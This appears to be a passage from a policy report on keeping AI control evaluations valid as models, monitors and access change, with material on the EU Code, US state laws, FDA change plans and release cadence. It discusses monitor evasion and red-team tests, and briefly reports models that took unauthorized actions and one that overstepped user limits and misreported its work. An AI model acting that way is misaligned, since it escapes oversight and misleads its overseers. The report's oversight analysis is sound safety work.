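When a developer deliberately changes a model and puts the changed version on the market, it must finish the full assessment and update the report before release. Other updates are due within a reasonable time. The pre-release deadline does not apply to a version that only the developer's own staff and agents use, although many of the agents covered by control evaluations work inside AI companies. It probably does apply when a company adds a new monitor to a model it sells, because the Code's glossary treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a different version.

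The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release. The company sends the AI Office the updated report within five business days of signing off on it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company therefore decides whether to accept the changed model again, and the AI Office may not see the complete evidence until the model is already in use.

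Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has triggered an update. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another model for every risk they have identified. Once a developer has released a more capable model, the six-monthly duty may no longer apply to the old one, although some customers will still use it.

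Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that someone bypasses. The coding company has almost no margin, so it would have to run more attempts or improve its safeguards before the first release. It could then make some small changes without undermining its justification.

As an ordinary customer, the coding company would have fewer duties but some useful rights. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's transparency chapter, which requires developers to update their documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years. Customers who build on the model can ask for information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The company could ask whether new training had changed how easily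 people can follow the model's reasoning, though the developer might withhold details by citing trade secrets.

If the company fine-tunes the model, it can become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to what it changed. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few customers will come near that amount. But the experiments with harmful medical answers showed that a little fine-tuning can change a small model considerably. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of whether fine-tuning has undermined a control evaluation.

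### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer also needs to know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three criteria:

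1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to that risk, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

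Suppose one of the coding company's benchmarks is its set of 200 tasks that test whether a model can do harm unnoticed. The old model succeeded at 20 and a new-generation model succeeds at 36, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The new model fails the second criterion unless the company can argue that the rise doesn't matter. Under the capability trigger, the company would keep its old result, because 36 is still well below the red team's 60. The Code is stricter here because it compares the new model with the old one rather than with the red team.

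A version with a little extra training is harder to judge. If it succeeds at 23 tasks, its success rate has risen from 10% to 11.5%, but the 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 8. That margin of error is hardly negligible. To narrow the range to 1 point either way, the company would need about 6,900 tasks for each model, or somewhat fewer if it gave both models the same tasks. The Code sets no confidence level, but it requires a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain.

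The third criterion covers monitorability. If a company finds that the new version's reasoning is harder to follow, it knows of a difference that weakens its safeguards, but it can avoid that knowledge by not measuring monitorability. The reference to "other reasonable grounds" limits how much the company can gain this way, though an explicit duty to measure would be better.

With this status, the developer no longer needs independent outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to do its own assessment and decide whether the old red-team attempts remain appropriate evidence.

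Appendix 2 does not prevent a developer from using each accepted version as the reference for the next, so small declines could also accumulate, as they did in the simulations of diagnostic software. The developer can avoid this by always comparing new versions with the one it used for the control evaluation. If a reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time for a model already in use.

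A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, proposes a looser version of the same idea. It would lift some of its requirements if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or critical risks from a model it has already evaluated. The exemption would not require benchmarks.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of diagnostic software often want to retrain it on new data, and a significant change would normally need a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, US law has let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

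- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with criteria for passing.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

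The manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the change is in the plan and passes the tests. If a company later seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with this one, it must use the version the FDA originally cleared, without any changes made under the plan. This prevents small declines under the plan from lowering the standard for the next device.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, undergoes a substantial modification. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects whether the system meets those requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and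 documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. These rules would not normally apply to a coding agent, and the Act has no conformity assessment for general-purpose models.

A control evaluation could have a plan like the FDA's, although no regulator currently offers to approve one. Changes with a simple test, such as removing a tool or adding reviewers in proportion to the number of tasks, are the easiest to include. The plan could let the company go from 10,000 to 20,000 tasks a day if it raises daily reviews from 100 to 200, gives reviewers as much time per task as before, and shows that the new reviewers do as well as the existing ones in the trial.

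The plan could also cover monitor updates. Suppose the company expects to retrain its monitor ten times a year on newly flagged tasks. The plan would describe the type of retraining and require, for each update, 528 new attempts of each serious kind, with none getting through. This would keep the total risk of wrongly accepting an update at about 5% a year for each kind. With two kinds, hidden flaws and data leaks, the red team would have to make 10,560 attempts a year. The company would avoid ten rounds of argument about methods but would still have to do the testing. The plan would also stop it from choosing a more convenient test after seeing a bad result.

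The plan could not usefully include a new generation of the coding model, a new tool with wide access, or shared memory. The FDA's approach requires the manufacturer to describe each change specifically, and "a more capable model" is not specific. The company could write down in advance how it would compare the red team with the new model, but it cannot list the kinds of harm that only the new model could cause. A briefly retrained model is a better candidate for the plan, provided the protocol requires new measurements of its covert ability and monitorability.

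Buhl and colleagues' example safety case, which allows for a year of better scaffolding and prompting, already works somewhat like such a plan. The EU Code includes only a small part of one. Measure 7.3 asks developers to describe in general terms how they will develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This gives the AI Office advance notice of changes, but the Office doesn't agree on tests or limits.

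ETSI TS 104 008, a technical specification from a European standards body, instead describes conformity assessment that continues while the system is in use. Assessors turn requirements into measurable quantities, collect evidence from the system and repeat the assessment in cycles. Events such as model updates start a new cycle, so the developer cannot wait for the next annual review. This approach would suit measurements such as the share of tasks that reach the monitor. But a new red-team test takes people and preparation, so someone would have to make sure that the cycle after a model update includes one, rather than combining new measurements with results from the old 300 red-team attempts.

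### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models.

| Law | Where it stands in December 2026 | What differs for modified models |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer can set its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer must describe its practices "in detail", and the regulator must agree to any reporting schedule other than every three months |
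| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | An outside auditor checks compliance every year |

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the later date for the framework and audits.

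The three laws use almost the same wording for modified models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains, among other things, how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same two duties. None of the acts defines a substantial modification.

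These provisions require developers to disclose assessments, but each developer's own framework determines which assessments it makes. If the framework doesn't provide for a control evaluation, the transparency report won't contain one. Developers must, however, follow the frameworks they publish. In New York, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. If a developer promised in its framework to run a new control evaluation after every change of monitor, the state could enforce that promise, which also gives developers a reason to promise less.

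A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others. For internal use, large developers' frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developers send the state a summary of any risk assessments, normally every three months. A developer could thus give its own agents a new model in January, and the state might not receive a summary of the risks until March.

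The laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would come under the laws if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 to train it further. A more efficiently trained model can stay below the threshold regardless of how capable it is.

Developers also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company that kept citing a control evaluation of an old configuration might break this rule, unless it acted in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances. No court seems to have considered the question.

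### Who decides what is material

A fair criticism of these rules is that they leave the most important judgment to the developer. The EU Code uses "materially" six times in its main trigger for updating a report and the accompanying examples, but its glossary doesn't define the word. The state laws let developers write their own test for a substantial modification. The people who apply these tests often want to release the new version, which gives them a conflict of interest similar to that of a team that classes its own monitor update as "minor".

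The Code's "reasonable grounds" requirement limits this discretion somewhat. The AI Office can challenge a judgment that no careful developer would have made, but only if it learns of the change. A regulator who hears only about changes that the developer considers material could be in the same position as the FAA engineers who did not know about the change to MCAS. The Illinois audit may help from 2028, because the auditor will see unredacted documents and can check whether the developer applied its own definition consistently.

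There is still a good case for flexible wording. How much a change matters depends on the safety margin. A rise in the miss rate from 1% to 1.6% puts the coding company over its limit but would hardly matter to a company whose limit was 5%. Fixed rules can also catch the wrong changes, as a rule based on version numbers would have done with Mythos, and numerical thresholds go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code warn that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, meant for the few most advanced models, may soon cover hundreds.

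Fixed schedules have drawbacks too. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a lobbying paper on the draft Code, argues that safety researchers would spend time on redundant documents if developers had to review their frameworks every six months. It proposes that developers report when a model's risks shift significantly. The final Code requires framework reviews every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework, and allows exceptions to the six-monthly Model Reports. Lobbyists have an obvious interest in fewer reports, but the argument is reasonable for a model that hasn't changed. It is weaker when the developer is the only source of evidence that nothing important has changed.

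None of these texts mentions control evaluations by name or specifically requires a developer to repeat one. The EU Code comes closest in Appendix 3.3, which requires developers to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, and to test them more thoroughly the more the case for accepting the risk depends on them. Its examples of adversarial pressure are attacks by people, such as fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards. But loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code requires developers to consider whether safeguards "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

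If a signatory's justification relies on a control evaluation, the Code may indirectly require a new evaluation. A change that materially undermines the evaluation also undermines the justification, so the signatory must do a full assessment, which must test the safeguards the justification depends on. The signatory can avoid repeating the evaluation only by arguing that the old result is still appropriate. This reasoning doesn't apply to a signatory that never ran a control evaluation and justifies its model in some other way, for example by arguing that the model is well aligned.

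Developers could use the list of conditions under Measure 7.2 to make the duty specific while keeping the flexible wording. A developer could name the configuration it tested and state that the control evaluation lapses when the untrusted model, the monitor or the agents' access changes, unless someone outside the project accepts a written argument that the result still holds. The AI Office could then compare each release with that list without deciding what "material" means. The coding company could do this in its first Model Report, but the Code sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer that wants more freedom can write a vaguer list.

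## Frequent releases and the cost of testing again

A rule that control evaluations expire whenever the model changes is practical only if the company can finish a new evaluation before the next model arrives. Model release dates are public, but there is much less information about how long the tests take.

### How often new models arrive

OpenAI released seven flagship models in the twelve months to early December 2026, counting the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The first was GPT-5.2, covered in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 AI model with improved capabilities*, and OpenAI announced the latest in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic releases new Opus models about as often. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date Opus 5 to 24 July, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date Opus 5.5 to 22 September, 60 days later.

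| Models | Releases counted | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flagship models | GPT-5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra | 11 December to 17 November | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's Opus models | 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 5 February to 22 September | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's most capable model | Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 5 February to 9 November | 10 weeks |
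| Google's Gemini models | 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 4 Carbon | 19 February to autumn | 9 to 13 weeks |

Google's interval is less certain. *AI Model Tracker* (2026) dates Gemini 3.1 Pro to February, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) date 3.5 Flash to 19 May, and Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) dates 3.6 Flash to 21 July. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) indicates only that Gemini 4 Carbon came out between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

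These averages leave out many smaller models. Counting every size, Anthropic released at least 13 models between February and November, or about one every three weeks. OpenAI probably had the shortest interval between releases. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that GPT-6 Sol came out in the week before 28 September. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol at its developers' conference. The conference opened on 29 September, so a customer who began testing GPT-6 Sol on its first day had about a week before the model was replaced.

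The software around the models changes even faster. Anthropic's platform notes have entries for 24 of the 49 days from 22 September to 9 November. Most have nothing to do with safeguards, but a few would matter to the coding company. For example, Haiku 5.5 reasons by default but leaves out the text of its reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary. If the company switched to it from Haiku 4.5 without noticing this difference, a monitor that relies on the reasoning text might not receive any.

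### How long the tests take, and what they cost

Figures for how long a full control evaluation takes are hard to find, but related work gives some idea. METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring took three weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At the current pace, OpenAI will release two more flagship models before that team finishes.

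Apollo's results may stay useful despite frequent releases. Apollo plans to assess four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt to do so. These claims are partly about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, so they could apply to more than one version, while a miss rate probably would not.

Suppose each of the red team's 300 attempts in the coding company's evaluation takes two hours to devise, run and check. The attempts then take 600 hours, or three weeks for five people. If the company repeats the evaluation every eight weeks, those five people spend more than a third of their year on it, not counting the time needed to look for new kinds of harm or compare the red team with the new model.

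Monitoring costs money even when nothing changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds a 20% overhead to inference, the computing used to run models rather than train them, though the cost varies a great deal between workloads. At that rate, a company that spends $1 million a year running its agents would spend another $200,000 on monitoring them. Changing monitors adds to the cost. If the company checks its new monitors by running them alongside the old ones for three weeks out of every eight, the average overhead rises from 20% to 27.5%.

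Developers have also had to move staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic made this change in response to incidents, so it is little evidence of the resources routine retesting requires. It does suggest that a shortage of people who can do such work can delay new products.

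### Time without valid evidence

Suppose a full revalidation takes *T* weeks, a new version arrives every *U* weeks, and the company starts using each version immediately. For the first *T* weeks, the company has no valid evidence about the version it is using, so it lacks valid evidence for *T*/*U* of the time. If *T* is longer than *U*, that share is 100%, because the next version arrives before the test is finished.

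| Testing time | New version every 3 weeks | Every 6 weeks | Every 8 weeks | Every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 33% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 weeks | 100% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 6 weeks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 17 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test in the last row takes about as long as Apollo's project. A company with the coding company's three-week test and OpenAI's eight-week interval between releases would lack valid evidence for 38% of the year.

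Real releases are irregular. If the intervals alternate between two weeks and ten, the average is still six, but with a three-week test, the version in use lacks a completed test for five weeks in every twelve, or 42% of the time, instead of half. However, every second version is replaced before its test is finished.

*U* must also include every change that invalidates the evaluation. If the coding company retrains its monitor ten times a year and installs six or seven new models, something important changes about every three weeks. With a three-week test, the company would have valid evidence almost none of the time. It could cut the number of changes to six or seven a year by installing each new monitor together with a new model. But if a combined test failed, the company would not know whether the monitor or the model was responsible.

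The model assumes that old evidence is worthless after a change, which is pessimistic. An old result about permissions may still hold, and old red-team attempts may still provide some evidence if the change is small. The model also assumes that every version eventually passes, which is optimistic.

The most important assumption is that the company starts using each version immediately. If it finishes testing each version before switching to it, it always has valid evidence, and *T*/*U* becomes the share of time it spends on an older model. With a three-week test and an eight-week interval, it would run the newest model 62% of the time. This delay is a modest drawback for a customer but a larger one for an AI developer, because the developer's own researchers want the new model as soon as it exists.

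### What developers reassess

OpenAI's policy comes closest to revalidation, because its safety reviews before internal use and before release cover the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI also checks monitorability during training and before deployment. A new model should trigger these reviews, but a company that copied the policy would need another trigger for changes within a stage, such as a new monitor for a model already in use.

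OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, bases its safeguard requirements on a model's capability. When a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) also commits the company to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges.

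This trigger had an effect on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and extended its monitoring from training and tests to all use of Astra with tools. But the framework's triggers do not fit control evaluations well. The 2025 update placed "undermining safeguards" and deliberate underperformance among its research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not track the way it tracks cybersecurity. A model could therefore become much better at getting past its monitor without reaching any level that required new safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

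OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification, and staff can halt a job within 35 seconds of deciding to. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests to the models. A system like this could also make approvals expire. If a job's justification named the configuration it covered, the job could lose its permission to run as soon as somebody changed the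 monitor.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. This resembles an impact analysis done after the fact. OpenAI paused again in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

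GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test delaying a release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set and at reporting what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after announcing the decision. The case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model because of its behaviour, but it is less clear whether OpenAI would do so because a control evaluation was out of date.

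Anthropic relies more on periodic reports. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, covering safeguards as well as models. When Anthropic releases a new model, it also publishes what has changed since the last report. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to provide an update after realising that one is needed. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that three to six months is a long time when models come out every two months, and that the policy requires nothing before a release. The 30-day allowance is also a problem, because staff could use a new model without an updated report for more than half of an eight-week interval between models.

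For models less capable than its frontier model, Anthropic mostly reassesses the model and compares it with a stronger one it has already assessed, as it did with Opus 5 and, in June, with Sonnet 5. It judged Sonnet 5's alignment risk very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The comparison with earlier Sonnet models is the one that matters to customers upgrading from them.

Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. When Anthropic changed some of Fable 5's safeguards after release, it revised the system card and listed the edits, including the removal of a footnote about alignment that no longer applied. Readers can use a list like this to see which statements described the old safeguards, but they would still need to know which tests Anthropic had repeated.

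Anthropic's recent pauses could give it more time for testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei argued that capabilities should improve more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short for slowing AI that improves itself. The wait seems more useful for revalidation, since it would cover two-thirds of a three-week test. But it applies only to capabilities research, so staff could give the model other work from the first day.

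The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguard reviews to capability. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before launching the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does so before large internal deployments. As with OpenAI's framework, giving an old model a new monitor would not by itself move the model to a new level.

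Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, and that temporary slowdowns are only a first step. Retesting also needs to be predictable and verifiable. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the length of most of their pauses after something had gone wrong, so an outsider could not have predicted how long the pauses would last or checked whether they were long enough.

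### Assumptions nobody has written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the twelve scored 10% or less on stating the assumptions their assurance depends on.

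For impact analysis, that last score is the most damaging, because engineers cannot check whether an assumption still holds if nobody has written it down. Suppose the coding company writes in its framework only that "human reviewers check suspicious activity". When the workload grows tenfold, that sentence is still true, so nobody has a reason to reexamine the evidence. If the company writes that reviewers read the most suspicious 1% of tasks, anybody can see that the evidence no longer applies. The Ariane 5 requirements had a similar gap.

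Stelling and colleagues also found that no developer scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Without a measurable limit, a developer cannot work out its safety margin or tell whether a change has used it up. The study also found that some frameworks had become weaker over time, with no change log or reason given. If a developer loosens its limit between two releases, the second model can pass even though the safeguards have got worse.

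The grades measure what developers promise in public, and a company may keep better records internally than its framework suggests. Scoring also involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Several developers have changed their policies since December 2025. Still, a developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could make much of the improvement without new research.

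### Ways to keep up

A company can shorten the test, run it less often, or limit the harm that might happen before the test is finished, but each approach leaves something untested.

| Approach | What it saves | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Automated regression tests | Staff time after every change | Harm that only the new model could do |
| Tiered retests | Full evaluations after small changes | Whatever the quick first test misses |
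| Limited rollout | Most of the damage if the safeguards fail | Rare behaviour and performance at full scale |
| Old configuration for risky work | The pressure to finish testing quickly | The new model on risky work |
| Wider safety margin | New evaluations after small losses | New kinds of harm and sudden jumps in ability |
| Slower releases | Evaluations of the versions in between | Changes to everything except the model |

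Automated regression tests are the obvious place to start, because a company can run them overnight. They would have caught the missing reasoning text from Haiku 5.5. OpenAI said in its 2025 update that it built a growing set of automated evaluations because models had begun to improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It still has experts do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. The coding company could similarly have its red team attack a few versions a year from scratch and compare the results with the automated tests' predictions.

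Tiered retests save more time but depend on sorting changes correctly. Suppose new models arrive every eight weeks, and the company gives one in three the full three-week test and the other two a three-day test of covert ability and monitorability. If it sorts them correctly, it lacks valid evidence for 27 days out of 168, or 16% of the time, compared with 38% if it tested every model fully. If one of the two models given the short test needed the full one, the company has no valid evidence for that model for all eight weeks, and the total rises to 80 days, or 48%. On these figures, tiers stop saving time once about a third of the decisions to use the short test are wrong. A sorting mistake also does more harm than an equally long gap during a full test, because the company does not know the gap exists and takes no precautions.

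A limited rollout is one such precaution. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both now release some models to selected partners first. If the company gives the new model 500 of its 10,000 daily tasks during the three-week test and adds 50 daily reviews for them, people see the most suspicious 10% of the new model's work. This limits the company's losses but teaches it almost nothing about its miss rate, and a quiet rollout is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Three weeks would cover only 10,500 tasks, so if one task in a million is a harmful attempt, there is only about a 1% chance that the rollout contains any.

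A company could keep the old configuration for risky work. For example, the old model could continue to handle code with access to customer data while the new one writes documentation. The old evidence stays valid as long as the two groups of agents cannot influence each other. But the company then has to maintain two systems, and it may not be able to keep the old one for long. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its platform on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5, which had been out for two days. Customers who relied on the old model had two months to validate a replacement. A company should ask about retirement dates before it chooses a model for its riskiest work.

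A wider safety margin can replace some of the later tests. Suppose each new model is 1.25 times as likely as the last to get harm past the safeguards. If the company starts with an upper bound of 0.5%, it can accept three such models before the bound exceeds 1%. If it starts with 0.25%, it can accept six. Establishing the lower bound takes 1,197 clean attempts at the start, compared with 1,800 for testing six models at 300 attempts each, and the safeguards must be good enough to pass. The company would still have to measure the increase every time. A single jump like the one from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 on LinuxArena would use up most or all of the margin between 0.5% and 1%.

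Slower releases lengthen *U*. A customer can get the same effect by skipping every second version, which cuts the share of time without valid evidence from 38% to 19%. Waiting can also reduce safety, because newer models sometimes behave better, as Mythos 5.2 did in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Delaying the public release does little for a developer whose own staff and agents are already using the model. OpenAI's May 2026 policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI), covers models the company has released and, only in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight.

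### Small steps or large ones

Many software engineers prefer frequent small updates, and there is a good argument for updating AI systems the same way. When little has changed, people can work out what caused a problem and go back to the previous version. For example, OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with a model from the same generation, see that it had become worse at staying within its limits, and leave the earlier model in place. Frequent updates also keep the red team in practice and give the company several chances a year to notice that the new model is catching up with the red team. With one large release a year, the company might find out only after the model was well ahead.

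The same example also shows that small updates can be risky, because the change from 6 to 6.1 made the model's behaviour worse in ways that mattered. Version numbers are a poor guide to risk. If people believe that small updates are safe, they will test them less.

Small declines are also much harder to measure, because the number of attempts needed to rule out a decline grows with the inverse square of its size. In the earlier example, ruling out a decline of half a percentage point took about 4,900 attempts on each version, and a quarter of a point would take about 19,600. If the company splits one update into two halves and tests each half to the matching standard, it needs eight times as many attempts in total. In practice, companies will run the same 300 attempts or fewer on each version, and several real declines could pass one after another. Comparing every version with the original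 configuration would eventually reveal the total decline, but by then the company may have been using a worse system for months.

Whether to release changes often or save them up seems to depend on the test each change requires. A fix to a log or a permission has a quick automatic check, so the company gains nothing by saving up such fixes. New models and new monitors need a red team, which costs about the same however small the change is. For these, fewer and larger updates are probably better, perhaps one every three or four months, with a full evaluation before each. Urgent security fixes are the exception, because leaving a known hole open during red-teaming could be riskier than installing the fix and testing it afterwards.
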